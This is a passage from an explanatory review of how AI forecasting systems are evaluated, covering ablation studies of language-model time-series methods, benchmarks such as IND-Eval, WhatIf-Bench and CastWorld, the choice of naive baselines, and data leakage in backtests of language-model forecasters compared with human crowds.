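Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, ran that comparison on three popular methods: OneFitsAll and CALF, which contain GPT-2, and Time-LLM, which contains LLaMA. Both language models are early by today's standards. All three methods work in roughly the same way. Trainable layers convert a stretch of the series into vectors like those a language model normally receives for words. These vectors pass through the language model, whose weights stay mostly fixed, and a final layer turns the result into a forecast without the model answering a question or writing any text.

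Tan and colleagues tested what the language model contributes to three forecasting methods, Time-LLM, CALF and OneFitsAll, by removing it, which is called an ablation. They built three ablated versions of each method. One version had no language model, and the other two replaced it with a single small neural-network layer or block trained from scratch. They measured absolute and squared error on 13 datasets, including electricity transformers, road traffic, flu cases and exchange rates, which gives 26 comparisons per method. The best ablated version beat Time-LLM in all 26, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19.

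These counts overstate the case against the language model, because it had to beat three other versions at once. If all four versions were equally good, each would come first in six or seven of the 26 comparisons, and OneFitsAll with its language model came first in seven. Time-LLM also looks better when compared only with the version that has no language model. It did worse in 16 comparisons, better in nine and tied in one. Tan and colleagues' rerun of Time-LLM had a higher squared error than its developers had published on all eight datasets that both papers used. On six of those datasets, the published error was lower than that of any ablated version. This does not show that the language model helped, because the ablated versions went through the same rerun and may have lost accuracy in the same way. But it is safer to conclude that the language model had no detectable benefit than that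 it did harm.

The other experiments support that reading. In CALF, Tan and colleagues replaced the weights GPT-2 had learned from text with random ones and trained the network on the series instead. Across 16 comparisons, this version was best eight times and the original method three times. Scrambling the order of the input raised Time-LLM's error on hourly electricity transformer data by 52%, and raised the error of the version without a language model by 56%, so the language model was not what made use of the order. With only a tenth of the training data, where prior knowledge should help most, Time-LLM and its version without a language model each came first eight times.

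On the weather data, Time-LLM had 6.6 billion parameters and took about 50 hours to train, while its ablated versions had about 250,000 parameters and took about two minutes.

Xu and colleagues call the evidence on language-model components mixed. They warn that an ablation that also changes the preprocessing or the tuning budget tests a different system and does not isolate what the text training contributed. Tan and colleagues guarded against this by keeping the rest of each method the same, but they acknowledge that their result is limited to series without any text. They did not rule out a use for language models in forecasting, and suggested looking for one in tasks that combine numbers with language.

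### Prompted, adapted and purpose-built models

The phrase "AI forecasting model" now covers three quite different things when the data are numerical.

A prompted language model is a general-purpose system, such as Claude or Gemini, that receives the past values as text and writes out the next ones without being trained on the series. An adapted language model, such as Time-LLM, contains a language model but needs training on series before it can forecast.

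Time-series foundation models are trained like language models, but on very large collections of numerical series instead of text. They can then forecast a series they have never seen with no further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM are well-known examples. *Time Series as Language* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the original Chronos works. The model rescales a series by its average, so that 10, 20 and 30 become 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, and then sorts each value into one of a fixed set of equal-width bins. Each bin is treated as a word, and the model learns to predict the next bin from the earlier ones. It gives a probability for every bin, so it produces a range of possible futures and not just a best guess.

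Later versions of Chronos dropped the bins. Other foundation models predict short runs of consecutive values, or the whole forecast period at once. These models are small compared with language models. Chronos-2 has about 120 million parameters and TimesFM-3 has 330 million.

Tan and colleagues' result applies to language models adapted for forecasting. It is little evidence about Chronos, which has no knowledge of text to remove, or about current language models that can reason about a series in words.

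### Dividing by the seasonal naive forecast

Benchmarks for these models usually report errors relative to the seasonal naive forecast. GIFT-Eval, which Taha Aksu and colleagues released in 2024, has 97 forecasting tasks and has become a common reference point. In October 2026, Haugland, Gulin and colleagues (2026), in *IND-Eval*, introduced a benchmark of industrial data that follows its scoring conventions. The main score is

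nMASE = model's MASE ÷ seasonal naive forecast's MASE

A score of 1.0 is a tie with the baseline, and a score of 0.8 means a skill of 20%. For a single series, the training-data error that MASE divides by is in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. This leaves the ratio of two errors over the same test period, which, unlike MASE alone, doesn't rise just because the horizon is long. Scores from different tasks are combined with a geometric mean, which avoids the contradictions that come from taking arithmetic averages of ratios.

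A combined score below 1.0 can still hide many losses. Haugland and colleagues trained three small forecasting models entirely on simulated series and tested them on the 54 GIFT-Eval tasks that have a single target series:

| Training data | nMASE on GIFT-Eval subset | Tasks where it beat seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|
| General simulator | 0.794 | 43 of 54 |
| Simulator of oscillating systems | 1.137 | 21 of 54 |
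| Half of each | 0.826 | 42 of 54 |

The best of these models removed about a fifth of the baseline's error but still did worse than it on one task in five. The second model's training data were designed to resemble sensor readings from troubled oil wells. It beat the general model on such readings, but on GIFT-Eval's broader mix of data it did worse than copying the last season. The baseline can therefore still reveal when a model's training data don't suit the task. But the first row suggests that the baseline is rather easy to beat. If a small model trained on no real series can score 0.794, a developer who reports 0.8 with a large one has not shown much.

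The released foundation models score better than 1.0 on the GIFT-Eval data that IND-Eval reuses, which cover electricity transformers (ETT), the electricity consumption of 370 clients, and simulated solar power. They also score better than 1.0 on the six industrial sources that Haugland and colleagues added.

| Data source | Naive | Chronos-2 | TiRex-2 | TimesFM-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETT | 1.28 | 0.853 | 0.856 | 0.836 |
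| Electricity | 2.05 | 0.680 | 0.723 | 0.699 |
| Solar | 1.74 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.869 |
| Mesa del Sol (microgrid) | 1.28 | 0.864 | 0.901 | 0.841 |
| 3W (oil wells) | 1.00 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.756 |
| NEATS (offshore drilling) | 1.00 | 0.915 | 0.899 | 0.924 |
| PRONTO (fluid flow) | 1.00 | 0.754 | 0.957 | 0.617 |
| Tablet compression | 1.00 | 0.744 | 0.736 | 0.729 |
| MetroPT-3 (train air supply) | 1.00 | 0.409 | 0.394 | 0.354 |
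| All nine, equally weighted | 1.217 | 0.755 | 0.779 | 0.713 |

All 27 scores for a model on a single source are below 1.0, so beating the seasonal naive forecast no longer distinguishes these three models from one another or from a merely adequate model. The scores also vary more between sources than between models. The average gap is 0.18 between two sources and 0.05 between two models on the same source.

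### When the season is missing

The naive forecast scores exactly 1.00 in five rows of the table because the season length m is 1 there, which makes the seasonal naive forecast identical to the naive one. Haugland and colleagues set m above 1 only when a fixed cycle runs through the whole task, fits within the history the models receive, and is visible in the data. Oil wells, drilling rigs and tablet presses have no such cycle. The microgrid has a daily cycle, but at one reading every ten seconds a day has 8,640 readings, and the models receive at most 4,096. The microgrid therefore has a seasonal baseline at two- and five-minute resolution and a naive (last-value) baseline at ten seconds.

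The meaning of an nMASE of 0.7 thus depends on the baseline. On the electricity data, TimesFM-3 has a skill of 30% against the seasonal naive forecast. The naive forecast, which repeats the last reading, has 2.05 times the seasonal naive error there, so the model's skill against it would be about 66%. On the drilling data, the model's skill is 8%, but this is measured only against the last reading, so the score doesn't show how well a better simple rule would have done.

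Repeating the last reading can be a very easy baseline to beat at a long horizon. Suppose a sensor fluctuates around a stable level, and today's reading carries no information about readings several hundred steps later. Forecasting the long-run average then has half the mean squared error of repeating the last reading, as climatology does relative to persistence in weather forecasting, and a typical error about 0.71 times as large. Always forecasting the average would therefore get an nMASE of about 0.71 on such a series, almost exactly TimesFM-3's combined score.

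Real industrial series are less tidy, so this does not mean that TimesFM-3 only learned to predict averages. On the train air supply, though, Haugland and colleagues kept only stretches with plenty of variation, where the last reading is a poor guess for the next half hour. The models' best scores, from 0.35 to 0.41, may be due in good part to this weak baseline. Comparing the models with an average of recent readings would show how much. Haugland and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no classical baselines beyond the naive ones.

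The season setting also matters on ordinary data. IND-Eval follows GIFT-Eval in using m = 1 for daily electricity use, although offices and factories use less at weekends. A seven-day season would probably make the baseline harder to beat on the daily electricity tasks, as it did with M5's shop sales.

The baseline is even weaker for probabilistic forecasts. IND-Eval's second score, nCRPS, evaluates forecasts of a whole range of values. TimesFM-3 scores 0.473 on nCRPS, compared with 0.713 for its best guesses. The seasonal naive rule doesn't produce a range, so the testers' software places symmetric bands around the copied value, with widths based on the rule's past errors. A model can gain on nCRPS by estimating uncertainty sensibly, without predicting any better where the series is going.

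### WhatIf-Bench and the last-value forecast

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) does include simple methods that use the same information as the AI systems. It tests how well models forecast a series' response to changes in the quantities that drive it, called covariates. One example is traffic speed after a change in how hard drivers brake. The history that a model receives contains several "events", during which one to five covariates move away from their usual values and the target series responds. The model then gets the covariates' future values and has to forecast the target through one more event.

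The series come from simulators of data centers, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The researchers added the effect of each covariate by formula, so they knew the right answer for any change they chose. This let them build two futures from each history. In a Replay future, the covariates repeat values from an earlier event, while in a Novel future they go beyond anything in the history. The benchmark has 37,665 tasks.

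Its skill scores use the naive forecast as the baseline. The language models received the numbers as text with anonymous column names, so knowledge of traffic or water pipes could not help them.

| System | Skill, all tasks | Replay | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, high reasoning effort | 72.5% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning effort | 70.0% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL (foundation model) | 61.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
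| XGBoost, tuned on the test set | 51.6% | 72.2% | 15.8% |
| XGBoost, untuned | 42.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Claude at medium effort scored 70.3%, so three of the four language-model settings reached 70%. Gemini at medium effort scored only 58.2%, below four of the seven foundation models, the best of which, t0-gamma, scored 64.5%. Anthropic has released stronger models since Opus 4.8, so these results are probably a lower limit on what language models can now do.

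XGBoost uses decision trees, like the method that won M5, but its task here was much harder. M5's winner learned from thousands of related series, while Ashok and colleagues fitted XGBoost separately to each history, with only the covariates at each time step as input. When they added recent values of the target and a few other features, its skill rose from 42.9% to 51.6%, slightly above the foundation models Chronos-2 and TabPFN-3.5. They chose the best version using the test results, which inflates its score, so they kept the untuned one as the official baseline.

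The naive forecast is a weak baseline for these tasks. In the traffic simulator, demand follows the same daily pattern for 30 days and the target is recorded every five minutes. The longest forecasts cover 864 steps, or three days, so the naive forecast repeats one reading through three nights and three sets of rush hours. Claude's skill at high effort is 88% on traffic and 46% on water networks, and part of that difference may come from the baseline. A forecast that repeated the previous day would be harder to beat. For Replay futures, a forecast that copied the target's response to the earlier event would also be harder to beat.

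Ashok and colleagues also report skill against linear regression, which uses the covariates, and Claude's skill falls from 72.5% to 63.1% on this measure. Comparing the remaining errors gives rough estimates against other baselines: about 52% against untuned XGBoost, 43% against tuned XGBoost and 22% against t0-gamma. The last figure somewhat understates Claude's skill, because Claude gave a single best guess while the foundation models earned credit for a range of outcomes. If only the best guesses count, it is about 34%. The language models do lead, but much faster systems achieve most of the headline 72.5%. Claude needs about 270 seconds for each series, while t0-gamma needs 0.04.

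Every system did worse on Novel futures. XGBoost's skill fell because a decision tree predicts averages of values it has seen, so its forecast barely moves when a covariate goes beyond its past range. Linear regression can extrapolate, but the true effects are mostly curved, and its errors were larger than those of the naive forecast. Skill on Novel futures was lower when events changed more covariates. With one covariate changed, Claude and Gemini at high effort both had a skill of 75%. With five, Claude had 19% and Gemini 15%, both below t0-gamma's 27%, while TS-ICL fell to −12% and linear regression to −50%. Claude's skill on Novel futures rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past events grew from one to 64.

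These tasks have no random noise beyond what is already in the simulated history, and every covariate matters. Daily sales of a single product, as in M5, are much noisier, so we shouldn't expect a 70% skill to carry over to them. Ashok and colleagues say they have not tested their findings on real, noisy data.

### CastWorld: an agent with context and tools

*CastWorld* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, November 2026) supplies as much context as possible, whereas WhatIf-Bench deliberately withheld it. The *CastWorld* benchmark has 1,310 forecasting tasks from 25 real datasets, including electricity prices, river flow, New York service requests and Walmart food sales. Each dataset comes with related variables, calendars of events, notes from the research literature and comparable past cases. The reference forecaster is an agent, a language model (DeepSeek-V4-Flash) that works in several steps and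 chooses which tools to use. It can look up context, run statistical analyses, obtain forecasts from four foundation models, revise its own forecast and choose which version to submit.

| Method | Type | MASE | Agent's error is lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMAX | statistical | 1.713 | 52% |
| LLMTime | prompted language model | 1.668 | 50% |
| TimesFM | foundation model | 1.261 | 34% |
| Time-LLM | adapted language model | 1.248 | 34% |
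| PatchTST | deep learning | 1.103 | 25% |
| Chronos | foundation model | 0.991 | 16% |
| MoiraiAgent | rival agent | 0.896 | 8% |
| CastWorld agent | agent | 0.828 | – |

The agent was the most accurate of 24 methods and had the best average rank across datasets. Its advantage depends on the baseline, at 52% over the only statistical method and 16% over a free foundation model. The 16% is the more useful figure because the agent can also call Chronos as one of its tools.

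Pan and colleagues left the seasonal naive forecast out of this comparison, and a MASE below 1 does not by itself show that a method beat it. When the task is to forecast the next 24 hours and the season is a day, every forecast is one season ahead, like the training errors in MASE's denominator, so the seasonal naive forecast should score about 1 unless the test period is unusually calm or turbulent. On tasks that forecast 30 days ahead, it would usually score more than 1. The agent's score of 0.828 is therefore probably better than the seasonal naive forecast's on average, but the margin on any one dataset is unknown.

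The omission matters because some of the agent's work is finding the seasonal pattern. Pan and colleagues describe a task in which the agent forecast a week of service requests in New York. It started with a combination of foundation-model forecasts, looked at the calendar and the weather, found that rain had little effect, and then rebuilt the difference between weekdays and weekends. Its error fell by 9.6%. Repeating the previous week's figures would have included the same difference without any of this analysis.

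Another question is how much of the agent's accuracy comes from the language model. Pan and colleagues tested seven sets of tools, their own and six from rival agents, with the same model on the same 250 tasks. On their 0-to-100 scale for forecast quality, the sets scored between 61.9 and 63.1. Six repeat runs of one unchanged setup scored between 62.2 and 63.0, so the choice of tools made little more difference than rerunning the test. The main comparison lacks a version of the agent without its language model, such as a plain average of its four foundation models, the kind of combination that did well in the M competitions.

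The context seems to help. In three tasks that Pan and colleagues examined, the agent's errors were lowest when it had the full context and not just the past values. Without domain-specific tools and knowledge, its MASE rose by 7% on a wind-power task but only 1% on the Walmart food sales. A few tasks also include information that a real forecaster could not have had. For the New York requests, the agent receives the actual weather for the days it is forecasting. The original Chronos uses only the past values of the series.

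### Had the models seen the answers?

Leakage is a risk here too, because the public series used to train a foundation model may include the values it has to forecast in a test.

Haugland and colleagues checked whether the three models in IND-Eval might have trained on benchmark data. No developer fully discloses its training data, so they compared each data source with the developers' documentation and sorted the evidence into "documented", "possible" and "unresolved". Electricity and Solar are documented in the training material of Chronos-2 and TiRex-2, and possible for TimesFM-3. ETT is possible for all three. Electricity ends in 2014, Solar in 2006 and ETT in 2018, and forecasters have reused them in many benchmarks. Overlap with a dataset does not prove that a model saw the test portion. For example, Chronos-2's developers excluded the test portions of all GIFT-Eval tasks but kept some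 of the training portions.

IND-Eval doesn't draw on M4, so this audit does not settle the question for M4. M4's test values had been public for more than seven years when the first of these three models came out. Foundation models learn from large public collections of series, and M4 is one of the largest. An M4 score from a current foundation model is therefore weak evidence of skill unless its developer can show that the model wasn't trained on the test values. The same applies to M5's sales figures, which have been public since 2020 and which CastWorld uses.

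Benchmark designers and model developers have tried several ways to keep test data out of training. GIFT-Eval's publishers offer a separate collection of training data that they describe as free of overlap with the tests, and TimesFM-3's developers used most of it. TiRex-2's developers also publish a version of their model trained without any GIFT-Eval data. IND-Eval adds six sources that no developer names in its training data, five of which were absent from the earlier benchmarks that Haugland and colleagues reviewed. WhatIf-Bench goes furthest by generating its own series and setting the covariates' effects by formula. This makes it very unlikely that any model has seen the answers, but it also makes the series less realistic.

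The effect of leakage on IND-Eval's scores is hard to measure. On the six new sources alone, TimesFM-3 scores 0.674, better than its 0.713 overall, and the ranking of the three models stays the same. Exposure may have given them little advantage, but five of the six new sources are also the ones where the baseline is just the last reading, so a weaker baseline could be hiding the effect. A cleaner test would use values recorded after the models' release, as M6 did with share prices. IND-Eval selected none of its data that way.

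### Baselines that still separate systems

The naive forecast is now too weak to rank systems on ordinary tasks, but it is still useful for detecting failure under unfamiliar conditions, as it was with five covariates on Novel futures. The seasonal naive forecast is a reasonable minimum if the tester sets the season correctly and reports the share of tasks on which a system loses to it, as well as the combined score. However, it is no longer enough to distinguish between good foundation models on IND-Eval.

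There are three harder baselines. The first is a small model, such as XGBoost, that receives recent values of the target and the same covariates as the AI system. Adding it changed the comparison considerably on WhatIf-Bench, and it runs in a fraction of a second. The second is a released foundation model, or the average of several, which anyone can now run without training. The third is the AI system with its language model removed. Only this one can show whether the language model is responsible for the result.

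The simple statistical methods that did well in the M competitions are largely missing from these benchmarks. IND-Eval and WhatIf-Bench have no exponential smoothing, and ARIMAX is CastWorld's only statistical method. A buyer can't tell from any of the three benchmarks how far the newest models are ahead of baselines like M4's Comb and M5's ES_bu, though adding these baselines would take very little computing.

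## Early claims of human-level forecasting, and leakage

Language models seem better suited to questions about events than to columns of numbers, because the answers to those questions often depend on news and judgment. Between October 2023 and September 2024, several research teams compared language models with crowds of human forecasters. Their conclusions ranged from failure to superhuman skill, partly because some crowds were much harder to beat than others, and partly because some tests may have let the models see the answers.

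### From a coin flip to the crowd

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered OpenAI's GPT-4 in a three-month tournament on Metaculus, a website where the public submits probabilities for future events. The test was live, so leakage was impossible. They used the tournament's 23 yes/no questions, on subjects such as a strike by American car workers and India's moon landing. They gave GPT-4 each question with its background text and settlement rule, and prompted it to act as a superforecaster. They recorded one forecast per question and compared it with the median human forecast at the end of the same day.

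GPT-4 had a Brier score of 0.20, against 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.07 for the crowd. Schoenegger and Park concluded that GPT-4 had not improved on the 50% forecast, because the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). But with only 23 questions, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's score runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.28, so GPT-4 could still have had considerable skill. The study did show that GPT-4 was worse than the crowd, which was closer to the truth on 18 questions. The crowd was unusually strong, or the questions were unusually easy for people who followed the news, since the crowd's median was on the right side of 50% on 22 of the 23.

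GPT-4 had little information about events after its training. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that supplies the missing news. A language model writes search queries, news services return articles, and a second model discards the irrelevant ones and summarizes the rest. Several models then reason about the summaries and give probabilities, which the system averages after dropping the extremes. One of these models was fine-tuned on reasoning that had produced better forecasts than the crowd's.

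"Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models" reports a backtest on 914 yes/no questions from five forecasting sites, all opened after 1 June 2023, by which time the models' training data had ended. The system had a Brier score of 0.179, where lower is better, and the crowd had 0.149. The best of 14 models without search, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208, and most of the others were close to the 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%. Compared with that baseline, GPT-4 alone cut the Brier score by 17%, the full system by 28% and the crowd by 40%.

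Whether a score of 0.179 is near the crowd's 0.149 is a matter of judgment. In a September 2024 critique, *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, objected to the wording. It pointed out that Halawi and colleagues had called a lead of more than 0.02 over the 50% forecast a large margin, yet described a score 0.03 behind the crowd's as nearing it. FutureSearch declared a conflict of interest, because cheap superhuman forecasters would make much of its own work obsolete. It still judged Halawi and colleagues' paper the best of those it criticized.

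Halawi and colleagues also reported that their system could beat the crowd if it forecast selectively. It had to forecast early, with at least five relevant articles, on questions where the crowd's probability was between 30% and 70%. On the 22% of forecasts that met all three conditions, the system scored 0.240 and the crowd 0.247. Both scores are close to 0.25, so neither had much skill, and the gap of 0.007 is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.005 and 0.004. The last condition also puts the crowd at a disadvantage, because it removes the questions on which the crowd was confident and usually right. Halawi and colleagues originally claimed in their abstract that the system surpassed the crowd "in some settings", but changed this to "in a certain relaxed setting" in the version published at NeurIPS.

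A day after that paper came out, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) reported in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that a much simpler method had matched a human crowd. They asked twelve language models the same 31 questions from a live Metaculus tournament, three times each, and took the median of all the answers to each question. The median scored 0.20, significantly better than 0.25. The human crowd scored 0.19, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.85).

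The 50% forecast was a fair minimum on this test. Fourteen of the 31 questions resolved "yes", so even forecasting 45% on every question, a base rate calculated from the outcomes themselves, would have scored 0.248. The models' average forecast was 57%, which suggests a bias toward "yes" that reduced their accuracy somewhat.

The claim of parity is much weaker. With 31 questions, the margin of error on the difference between the two crowds' scores is about plus or minus 0.08. Schoenegger and colleagues added an equivalence test that treated any difference below 0.081 as too small to matter. FutureSearch noted that always forecasting 50% scores only 0.06 worse than the human crowd, which is within that limit. The scores are too noisy for the 50% forecast to pass the formal test with 31 questions, but it would pass with a few hundred, so passing the test does not show human-level skill.

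The median forecast of twelve models and GPT-4 alone in 2023 both scored 0.20. The first result was treated as matching the crowd, which scored 0.19, and the second as a failure, because the crowd scored 0.07. The two systems were not necessarily equally good, since scores from different questions are not comparable. But readers need to know how good the crowd was to interpret a claim that a system "matched the crowd".

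The crowd's strength also depends on when testers record its forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues took the human median within about two days of a question's opening, and on 15 of the 31 questions the forecasters could not yet see their combined forecast. In a second experiment, they showed GPT-4 and Claude 2 a later, more accurate median after the models had made their own forecasts. GPT-4 improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2 from 0.22 to 0.15. However, simply averaging each model's first forecast with the human median gave better scores, 0.13 and 0.14, than letting the models decide how far to move.

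Letting a model forecast later than the humans it is compared with can favor the model more directly. FutureSearch criticized another 2024 paper, *Reasoning and Tools for Human-Level Forecasting* by Hsieh and colleagues, for comparing prices on the prediction market Manifold from 15 April 2024 with model forecasts made at a later, unspecified date. The paper relied on a date filter to keep newer information out of the model's searches. The questions all resolved within two weeks, and FutureSearch suspected that many had few traders and therefore unreliable prices.

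### The "superhuman" claim

In September 2024, *Superhuman Automated Forecasting* (Phan, Zeng and colleagues) announced a bot called FiveThirtyNine for the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. The bot used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search for news, list reasons for and against, and give a probability. In a backtest on 177 events, Phan and colleagues reported an accuracy of 87.7% (±1.4) for the bot and 87.0% for the Metaculus crowd. They argued that crowds are mostly superhuman, so a bot that performs about as well as a crowd is superhuman too.

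The bot's Brier score was 0.0934 and the crowd's was 0.0952, a skill of 2% against the crowd. But Phan and colleagues had first rescaled the bot's probabilities with Platt scaling, a fitted formula that moves all of a forecaster's probabilities toward or away from 50%. Without rescaling, the bot scored 0.0999, worse than the crowd. Phan and colleagues did not rescale the crowd's forecasts, and FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if they had. Rescaling improved the bot's score by 0.0065, and the crowd would have beaten the bot with an improvement of more than 0.0018.

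Critics responded within days, many of them in the LessWrong discussion *AI forecasting bots incoming*. Danny Halawi, who had led the earlier study, ran the bot's code on 324 other questions that opened after November 2023. The bot scored 0.195 and the crowd scored 0.141. The crowd did worse than on the original 177 questions, which shows that the new ones were harder, but difficulty alone does not easily explain how the bot went from 2% ahead of the crowd to 38% behind. Halawi suspected leakage. One commenter wanted an independent check before trusting the rerun, which is reasonable because Halawi had published a competing system.

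| Test | Questions | System | Crowd | Skill against 50% | Skill against crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2023 (live) | 23 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 20% | −186% |
| Halawi and colleagues (backtest) | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 | 28% | −20% |
| Median of twelve models (live) | 31 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 20% | −5% |
| FiveThirtyNine, unscaled (backtest) | 177 | 0.0999 | 0.0952 | 60% | −5% |
| FiveThirtyNine, rescaled (backtest) | 177 | 0.0934 | 0.0952 | 63% | 2% |
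| Halawi's rerun of FiveThirtyNine (backtest) | 324 | 0.195 | 0.141 | 22% | −38% |

The only positive number in the last column comes from a backtest, after an adjustment that only the machine received.

### Questions that give away their answers

A backtest can leak information about outcomes even if the model never sees a document from after the forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways this happens. It shows that these leaks exist and that a system could use them unintentionally, but it does not prove that any particular claim would be weaker without them.

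Paleka and colleagues call the first problem logical leakage. Suppose someone from 2035 asks whether we will find alien life before 2040, and can already grade our forecast. The answer must be "yes", because a "no" could not be certain until 2040. Backtests often put the model in this position. Halawi and colleagues collected questions that had resolved by January 2024, including "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could only have resolved "yes" by then. Paleka and colleagues found this flaw in at least 3.8% of that dataset and at least 10% of PROPHET, a later benchmark by Tao and colleagues.

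If 3.8% of the 914 test questions were affected, or about 35, a system that answered them all perfectly would lower its overall Brier score by about 0.007, compared with scoring its average of 0.179 on them. That is roughly a quarter of the gap between the system and the crowd. The system could do this only if it worked out that it was in a backtest, and there is no evidence that it did. Testers can prevent the problem by including a question only if they could have confirmed every possible answer by the time of the backtest.

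Halawi and colleagues did avoid a related leak by basing their forecast dates on each question's official closing date rather than the date it resolved. "Will the Starship rocket lift off before 1 May?" resolves early only if the answer is "yes", so if they had spread the dates evenly between opening and resolution, closely spaced dates would have hinted at a "yes". For a question that stays open for 70 days, their formula gives forecasts on about days 2, 5, 13, 30 and 69.

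Questions that a language model writes from old news articles have a different flaw, which is that their details can give away the answer. News reports mostly describe things that happened, and they include details nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One question in a dataset by Dai and colleagues asks whether a body will be found in a trash can on a specific block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. A sensible forecaster asked this in advance would say almost 0%, but anyone who knows the question came from a news article would say almost 100%.

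Later events can also keep questions out of a dataset. Journalists write less about a company after it closes, so a dataset drawn from later news will rarely include a question about the company's revenue in the following quarter. A forecaster could reasonably have faced that question the year before, and the answer would have been zero.

### Search results from the future

Systems that search the web need a filter that hides everything published after the forecast date. Phan and colleagues relied on the search engine's date setting. In the LessWrong discussion, one critic tested this setting with an example from their announcement, searching for an Israeli attack on Iran and limiting results to before October 2023. The first result was dated August 2022 but contained updates from 19 April 2024.

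It was unclear how common this is until El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) audited search engines' date filters on about 390 resolved Metaculus questions in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They set the filter to each question's opening date and fetched roughly 100 pages per question through Google and nearly as many through DuckDuckGo. A language model rated how much each page revealed about the answer, and its ratings exactly matched those of human raters on 76% of 134 sampled documents.

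| | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| Pages with later information | 33% | 35% |
| Questions with at least one major leak | 71% | 81% |
| Questions with at least one page that gives the answer | 41% | 55% |

Some pages, such as a database of missile tests, had been updated for years but kept their original date. Others had old text beside a new sidebar. For example, a 2016 article about North Korea linked to a story about a missile launch in December 2023, which revealed the answer. Some pages displayed the wrong date, so a second filter that reads the date from the page would also fail. A few revealed the answer by omission. For example, a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war answered the question "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?"

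El Lahib and colleagues then measured how much leaks improve a model's score. They gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b different sets of documents for 93 questions from 2025, each of which had at least one page that gave the answer. The model scored 0.244 with no documents and 0.242 with only clean ones, barely better than always saying 50%. With only the pages that leaked strongly, it scored 0.108. Switching from clean to leaked pages raised its skill against the 50% forecast from 3% to 57% without any change in its ability to forecast. In an ordinary backtest the leaked pages would be mixed with dozens of clean ones, so the effect would probably be smaller. The same model also judged which pages leaked, so it could have misread a page the same way both times.

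Even a page that has not changed since its date can leak later information through its position in search results, because search engines rank old pages using current information about what mattered. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute was prominent, although few outsiders had heard of it then. Articles that predicted an event correctly may also attract more readers and links afterwards, so the top results a model reads can be biased toward what later happened. A date filter cannot remove this bias. Paleka and colleagues suggest simple keyword ranking, or ranking software old enough to avoid the bias, and accept that the search results would be worse.

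Filters that delete suspicious pages can also introduce bias. For example, a filter can delete an article because its publisher later corrected an error in it. The original article might have misled a forecaster at the time, so deleting it makes the backtest easier than the real task.

### What the model already knew

Phan and colleagues assumed that GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023. Halawi found that the model knew Mike Johnson had replaced Kevin McCarthy as US House speaker at the end of that month, which was the subject of a question in the Metaculus data. Developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may be out of date, and don't guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. The date may also cover only the main training text, while later training on people's preferences adds newer information.

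Paleka and colleagues asked the same model, GPT-4o, when President Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, and it replied that it had no record of a meeting. When they told it that its knowledge ended in November 2023, it gave the correct date, 15 November. They add that newspapers were already discussing such a meeting in October, so the model may have guessed.

The safest rule is to use only questions that opened after a model's release, or at least a few months after its stated training cutoff. This is getting harder because developers now release models sooner after the cutoff and replace them faster, which leaves fewer resolved questions for testing, most of them short-term.

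A model may also have had access to past human forecasts, since prediction sites publish them. A model that repeats them can match a crowd without any forecasting ability.

### Baselines that detect leakage

Comparing a system with a crowd doesn't reveal most of these problems, but a deliberately handicapped baseline can reveal some of them. Paleka and colleagues trained DeBERTa, a small language model from 2021, to answer test questions from their wording alone. It had no search and was too old to know the outcomes. On questions that Dai and colleagues had generated from news, such weak classifiers were right more than 80% of the time on yes/no questions (chance is 50%) and up to 80% of the time on four-option questions (chance is 25%). When Paleka and colleagues regenerated the questions with a newer model and better prompts, the classifier still got 55% on four options.

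The classifier did much worse on questions that people had written, scoring 55% on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold, where guessing would again get 50%. A score of 80% on the generated yes/no questions is therefore not evidence of forecasting ability, but 80% on the Metaculus questions would be well above what the classifier got from the wording alone.

A question-only model can also score well without exploiting flaws in the test. It can learn, for example, that questions about coups usually resolve "no", as a careful base-rate forecast would. Testers could check whether its score comes from base rates by running the same model on live questions of the same kind, where base rates would still help but clues left by the way the test was built would not.

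The second handicapped baseline is the full system without its search tools. It tests how much search contributes, much as removing the language model from systems that forecast numerical series showed that it hardly changed the forecasts. On Halawi and colleagues' questions, GPT-4 without search scored 0.208, so search, extra training and averaging together account for the improvement to 0.179. That improvement could come from skill or from leaked articles, and this baseline can't distinguish the two. But if the model without search already does far better than base rates would allow, either the wording of the questions reveals the answers or the model learned them in training. A large improvement when search is added is a reason to inspect the search results.

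Many testers have used a different check, which compares a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. The study scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorized any outcome, and then split the questions into earlier and later halves. Four of the five did significantly better on the earlier half, by as much as 0.061 on the Brier score relative to the crowd. A tester would normally read that gap as leakage, but it arose because the models' knowledge went out of date after training.

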